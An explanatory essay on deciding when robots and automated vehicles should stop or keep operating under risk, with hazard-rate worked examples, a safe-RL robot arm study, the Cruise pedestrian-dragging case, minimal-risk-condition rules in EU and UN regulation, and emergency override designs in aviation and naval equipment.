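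Learning the cut-off from operators carries a different risk. Gupta and colleagues suggest showing an operator every alarm at first and training a simple model on the ones the operator dismisses. But if each alarm correctly indicates a 5% chance of failure, an operator who dismisses ten of them has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, and the model would then learn to suppress correct alarms.

### Time spent and time still to run

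Whether time in a risky state is the right thing to count depends on the robot's hazard rate λ, measured here per second. The probability of failing before the job ends is

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ dt)

where the integral covers the time still to run. Suppose an overloaded robot has a constant hazard rate of 0.001 per second, a failure would cost 100 and a stop would cost 10, in any unit. If the robot needs another 60 seconds, P is 5.8%. The expected cost of failure is 5.8, so carrying on is cheaper than stopping. If it needs another 120 seconds, P is 11.3% and it should stop. The break-even point is 105 seconds, or 53 seconds if the model is badly calibrated and the true hazard rate is twice the estimate.

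The time already spent in the overload does not affect this calculation. A robot that has been overloaded for ten minutes and needs one more minute should carry on, while a robot that has just picked up the load and needs two minutes should put it down. A monitor that stops the robot after five minutes of overload would wrongly stop the first robot and let the second continue.

The break-even point is not a time limit after which the robot should stop, either. For a two-minute job, the average cost is 10 if the robot stops immediately, 11.3 if it finishes, and 15.2 if it runs for 60 seconds and then stops. The last option is worst because the robot takes the risk of running and usually incurs the stopping cost as well.

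Slowing down helps only if it reduces the hazard rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the job. At half speed, the two-minute job takes four minutes. If the hazard rate grows with the square of speed, P falls from 11.3% to 5.8% and finishing becomes worthwhile, provided the delay itself does little harm. If the hazard rate is proportional to speed, P does not change. If the hazard rate does not depend on speed, as might be true of a weak joint holding a heavy load, P rises to 21%.

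Time already spent in overload matters when damage accumulates, as in Miner's sum or a warming motor. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.00001 per second for every second of overload. A further 60 seconds of overload carries a 1.8% risk at the start and a 10.2% risk after 150 seconds. With the same costs as before, the robot should abandon a job that has 60 seconds left if it has been overloaded for more than 146 seconds. A cut-off on accumulated time makes sense here, but it should depend on how long the job has left.

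A persistent warning can also reveal a fault. Suppose 5% of a robot's slip warnings come from a damaged wheel, which keeps the warning on, and the rest come from sensor glitches that last 2 seconds on average. If glitches end at random, a warning that has lasted 10 seconds has an 89% chance of coming from a damaged wheel. The estimated hazard rate should then be much higher than when the warning began, even though the wheel is no worse.

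Surviving an overload can be evidence for carrying on. Suppose half of a company's arms have weak joints, with a hazard rate of 0.01 per second under an overload, and the other half have sound joints, with a rate of 0.0001. If an arm has held the load for five minutes, the chance that its joints are weak falls from 50% to 5%, and its expected hazard rate falls by almost 90%. A five-minute cut-off would therefore stop the arm just when there was strong evidence for carrying on. This reasoning holds only if the load does not wear the joints.

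Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, apply similar reasoning to a robot following a path. They object to planners that simply add up the risk at each step. Thirty steps with a 5% risk each would add up to 150%, whereas the chance of failing at least once is 79%. Their formula multiplies the chances of success instead:

risk of path = 1 − ∏(1 − r)

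Each hazard has its own r at each step, which can depend on the route so far. The risk of hitting a nearby wall depends only on where the robot is, but the risk of a sharp turn depends on the previous two steps, and the risk of a tangled tether can depend on the whole route. The motivating case is the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, where rescuers sent a robot down a borehole four times in 2007. It failed every time, once because the tether tangled and broke.

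The planner looks back only two steps, so it can find the safest path when the hazards are turns and walls, but it cannot guarantee this for tethers. The formula also assumes that different hazards at the same step are independent once the history is known. It is useful for deciding whether to stop because it separates the route so far, which helps determine each r, from the steps still ahead, which are the only ones the robot can avoid by stopping.

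### A robot arm that acts on estimated risk

Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, built a controller that checks each movement of a robot arm before the arm makes it. One neural network proposes a movement every tenth of a second. The controller then estimates the risk of a collision if the arm made that movement and afterwards moved only to avoid obstacles. If the risk is too high, a second network, trained only to avoid collisions, chooses the movement instead.

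The researchers tested this in simulation with objects orbiting the arm, balls thrown at it, and a person reaching past it without paying attention to it. To make the test hard, they had the arm propose random movements. They also tried an older method in which the arm brakes to a halt instead of evading. The average times to a collision were:

| Surroundings | No protection | Braking | Evading |
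|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting objects | 3 s | 14 s | More than 2,000 s |
| Thrown balls | 3 s | 21 s | 160 s |
| Person reaching | 3 s | 32 s | 72 s |

In the last column, the controller simulated 2 seconds ahead, while for braking it needed to simulate only the 0.3 seconds or so that the arm took to stop. The longer simulation does not explain the difference, because evading still gave 63 to 170 seconds when the controller looked only half a second ahead. Evading also replaced fewer of the proposed movements. The braking arm avoided hitting the table or itself, but once it had stopped, it could not move out of the way of anything else.

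The comparison counts every collision equally, but a person who brushes against a stationary arm is in much less danger than one hit by a moving arm, so braking may be better at preventing injuries than the table suggests. Much of the remaining risk around the person came from not knowing where the hand would go. When the simulated person's movements were known in advance, the evading arm went more than 2,000 seconds without a collision.

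On the researchers' computer, simulating 2 seconds ahead took two to five times as long as the movement itself, which was too slow for a real arm. They therefore trained a third network on earlier simulations to estimate the probability of a collision, and its estimates took less than a fifth of the available time. Judging risk from the arm's present state tended to trigger the evasion too late, which is a further weakness of any rule that waits for a robot to spend time in a risky state. Judging it from the predicted next state gave better results.

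The threshold sets how cautious the arm is. The researchers trained arms to reach for a series of targets, with thresholds that replaced different shares of movements at the start of training. These are the results for one version of the risk network:

| Surroundings | Movements replaced at the start | Targets per second | Time to a collision | Targets per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reaching | 6.5% | 0.79 | 96 s | 76 |
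| Person reaching | 7.5% | 0.49 | 191 s | 94 |
| Thrown balls | 15% | 0.70 | 69 s | 48 |
| Thrown balls | 30% | 0.52 | 89 s | 46 |

With the person, more caution doubled the time to a collision but raised the number of targets per collision by only about a quarter, because the arm worked more slowly. With the balls, the cautious arm had slightly more collisions for the same amount of work. A company that needs a fixed number of parts moved should therefore compare risk per part, not per hour.

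Kiemel and colleagues chose each threshold to replace a certain share of movements rather than to keep the probability of a collision below a stated limit. Acting on estimated risk worked in their simulations, but they did not show whether the network's probabilities are accurate enough for a cost calculation like the one above. They also ran the controller on a real KUKA arm, assuming that the orbiting objects moved as in training. This test showed that the method is fast enough for a physical robot, but did not establish whether it would protect a person standing next to one.

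### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed penalty of 10 for stopping is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a flat warehouse floor. A walking humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls if a safety system cuts the power. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 170 J, over 30 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg load moving at 1 m/s. Machine designers distinguish between cutting power immediately, braking under power before cutting it, and braking with the power left on. A humanoid needs time under power to crouch or sit down, and it is still exposed to whatever made it stop while it does so.

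Stopping a car can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard. The second car would need about 7 m more road to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead and the second still brakes at 8 m/s², the second can stop with about 13 m to spare. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line. After varying the braking rate and the reaction time of the driver behind, the researchers concluded that this response could be unsafe.

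The harm from a stop belongs in the same calculation as the harm from carrying on. If stopping in a lane has a 5% chance of causing a collision with a loss of 100, the expected loss from a stop rises from 10 to 15, and the break-even time in the earlier example rises from 105 to 163 seconds. Engineers can also keep this loss low by planning ahead. Some researchers on remote driving propose always keeping a clear corridor ahead of the vehicle, long enough for it to brake if the connection fails.

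A Cruise robotaxi seriously harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 by moving after it had stopped. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), a hit-and-run driver struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for 20 feet.

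Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but here it was far more dangerous because the car's software had missed that a pedestrian was trapped underneath. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Waiting is also risky, since the car blocks the lane. Suppose a pedestrian is trapped in one in 20 such crashes, and moving the car would then do harm of 100. Moving immediately has an expected harm of 5. A 30-second wait with a hazard rate of 0.0001 per second has an expected harm of 0.3, if the hazard would also do harm of 100.

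Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) treats the dragging as a separate loss event that followed the initial stop. Any stop rule therefore needs to treat stopping and moving out of the way as separate decisions, and the second needs its own check that moving is safe.

### What a minimal risk condition is

In automated driving, the usual response to leaving the ODD is to seek a minimal risk condition (MRC), usually a stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, calls the way a vehicle reaches this condition a "minimal risk manoeuvre". ISO (2024) divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder, and sets out principles for choosing between them.

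The risk in a minimal risk condition (MRC) is not necessarily minimal. According to the teleoperation paper, it can exceed the level that people accept, in which case the MRC is not a safe state. The paper also argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, although it may happen to end up in an MRC.

How good a stop has to be also depends on which limitations are taken into account. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an attainable MRC, the best state the vehicle can reach with its actual driving software, from an expected MRC, which allows for limits in the road and the rest of the vehicle but not in the software. If a car's software can only stop in its lane but the road has a wide, empty shoulder, the attainable MRC is a stop in the lane and the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder. The SAE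 definition corresponds to the attainable MRC, so a developer could meet it with software that makes poor stops.

Leaving the ODD can also make an MRC unreachable. In the teleoperation paper's main example, an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver cannot stop the car, and the driving software is in conditions it was not designed for. The paper proposes permitting remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the vehicle to an adequate stop. ISO's standard instead requires the driving software itself to perform this manoeuvre.

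### What the rules require in 2026

ISO 34503 calls for a vehicle at the edge of its ODD either to hand over to a person who is ready to drive or to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under the SAE taxonomy, a system may operate briefly outside its ODD without this necessarily counting as an exit if conditions change quickly, such as when weather worsens or something hides the lane markings.

The EU's driverless-vehicle rules also allow responses other than stopping. A vehicle's control strategy for reaching an ODD boundary can include a lower maximum speed, help from a remote operator or a minimal risk manoeuvre. After such a manoeuvre, a person on board or at a remote station may ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if it can do so safely. The rules define unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations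 within the ODD, so they provide no such benchmark for the risk outside it, where the vehicle has to choose between stopping and carrying on.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The car must go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. If it only seems to leave its operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a temporary positioning error, it may carry on once it confirms that it is still inside. As in a cumulative-sum test, one odd reading is not enough to end the trip. The rule sets no time limit for the confirmation, and a car at 30 km/h travels more than 8 m every second while it checks.

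On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global technical regulation for automated driving. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) lists China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as its joint developers. The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which avoids implying that the risk is as low as possible. If a system relies on a person as its fallback and that person does not respond, the system must bring the vehicle to this condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

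The UN rules largely let the manufacturer decide how and where a vehicle stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the rules determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where it does so. In that condition, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, so a vehicle could follow the rules and still stop somewhere riskier than necessary.

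Regulators intend to use manufacturers' own evidence to catch bad choices. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor how they perform on the road. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on this evidence than on tests with fixed pass marks. That is sensible because a car can meet so many conditions, but it depends on collecting the right data. In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April that the text did not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or when it had conflicts with other traffic on the way to that condition. Without those reports, regulators would have little data on how dangerous stopping is.

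None of this is binding everywhere yet. The global regulation applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says a country can decline if it gives reasons. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements. A parallel UN regulation, No. 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

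### Exceeding the limits on purpose

Carrying on is sometimes right even when failure is likely. If a stop would cost 1,000 and a failure 100, the robot should continue whatever the hazard rate. Engineers in other fields have long built machines that people can push past their normal limits in an emergency, but they disagree about who should decide to do so.

Some helicopter engines have special ratings for use after another engine has failed. US aviation regulations define a 30-second rating and a 2-minute rating, each of which the pilot may use up to three times in one flight. Mechanics must inspect the engine afterwards. This time-and-count rule suits the engine because the damage accumulates. The regulator and the manufacturer accept the extra wear in advance, so the pilot only has to decide whether the emergency is real.

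Naval ships can have a switch called a battle short, which bypasses protective shutdowns so that equipment keeps running in combat. A pump or radar that shuts down to protect itself could lead to the loss of the ship. But the shutdowns may also protect the crew from fire or electric shock, and leaving the switch on after the fighting removes that protection for no benefit. Unlike the engine ratings, a simple bypass has no built-in time limit. Adding one would prevent the switch from staying on by mistake, but it could also cause the equipment to shut down during a battle.

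Airliners differ in whether the pilot can override their limits. In normal operation, the flight computers of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft prevent the pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g with the flaps up. Boeing's 777 resists some manoeuvres beyond its normal limits, such as steep banks, but the pilot can override it by pushing harder. With the usual safety factor of 1.5, a structure designed for 2.5 g should withstand 3.75 g, so a hard limit at 2.5 g keeps the pilot from using some of the aircraft's strength.

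Supporters of limits that pilots can override can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g and landed the damaged aircraft. A limiter might have slowed the recovery, though one that also restricted the bank angle might have prevented the dive. The 2001 crash of an American Airlines Airbus A300 supports the case for hard limits. After flying through another aircraft's wake, the co-pilot repeatedly made full reversals of the rudder, which the controls of this older design did not prevent. The tail fin broke off under more than its ultimate load, and 265 people died.

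A hard limit also depends on accurate sensors. In 2008, false readings of the airflow angle led a Qantas Airbus A330's computers to push its nose down sharply in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. A robot that acts on a learned risk model could fail in the same way if the model's estimate is wrong far from its training data, because the robot would override a person who can see that nothing is wrong.

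The strongest reason to restrict overrides is that the person who chooses to carry on may not bear the harm from a failure. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100, of which 5 falls on the operator and 95 on bystanders, while stopping causes the operator a loss of 10. An operator who counts only personal losses would carry on even if failure were certain. A worker alone with a robot arm in a fenced cell therefore has a better claim to an override than a passenger in a robotaxi. The EU's rules partly follow this division. A person on board a driverless vehicle may ask it to start a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive it in that role, and the valet-parking rules treat recognised misuse as a reason to stop.
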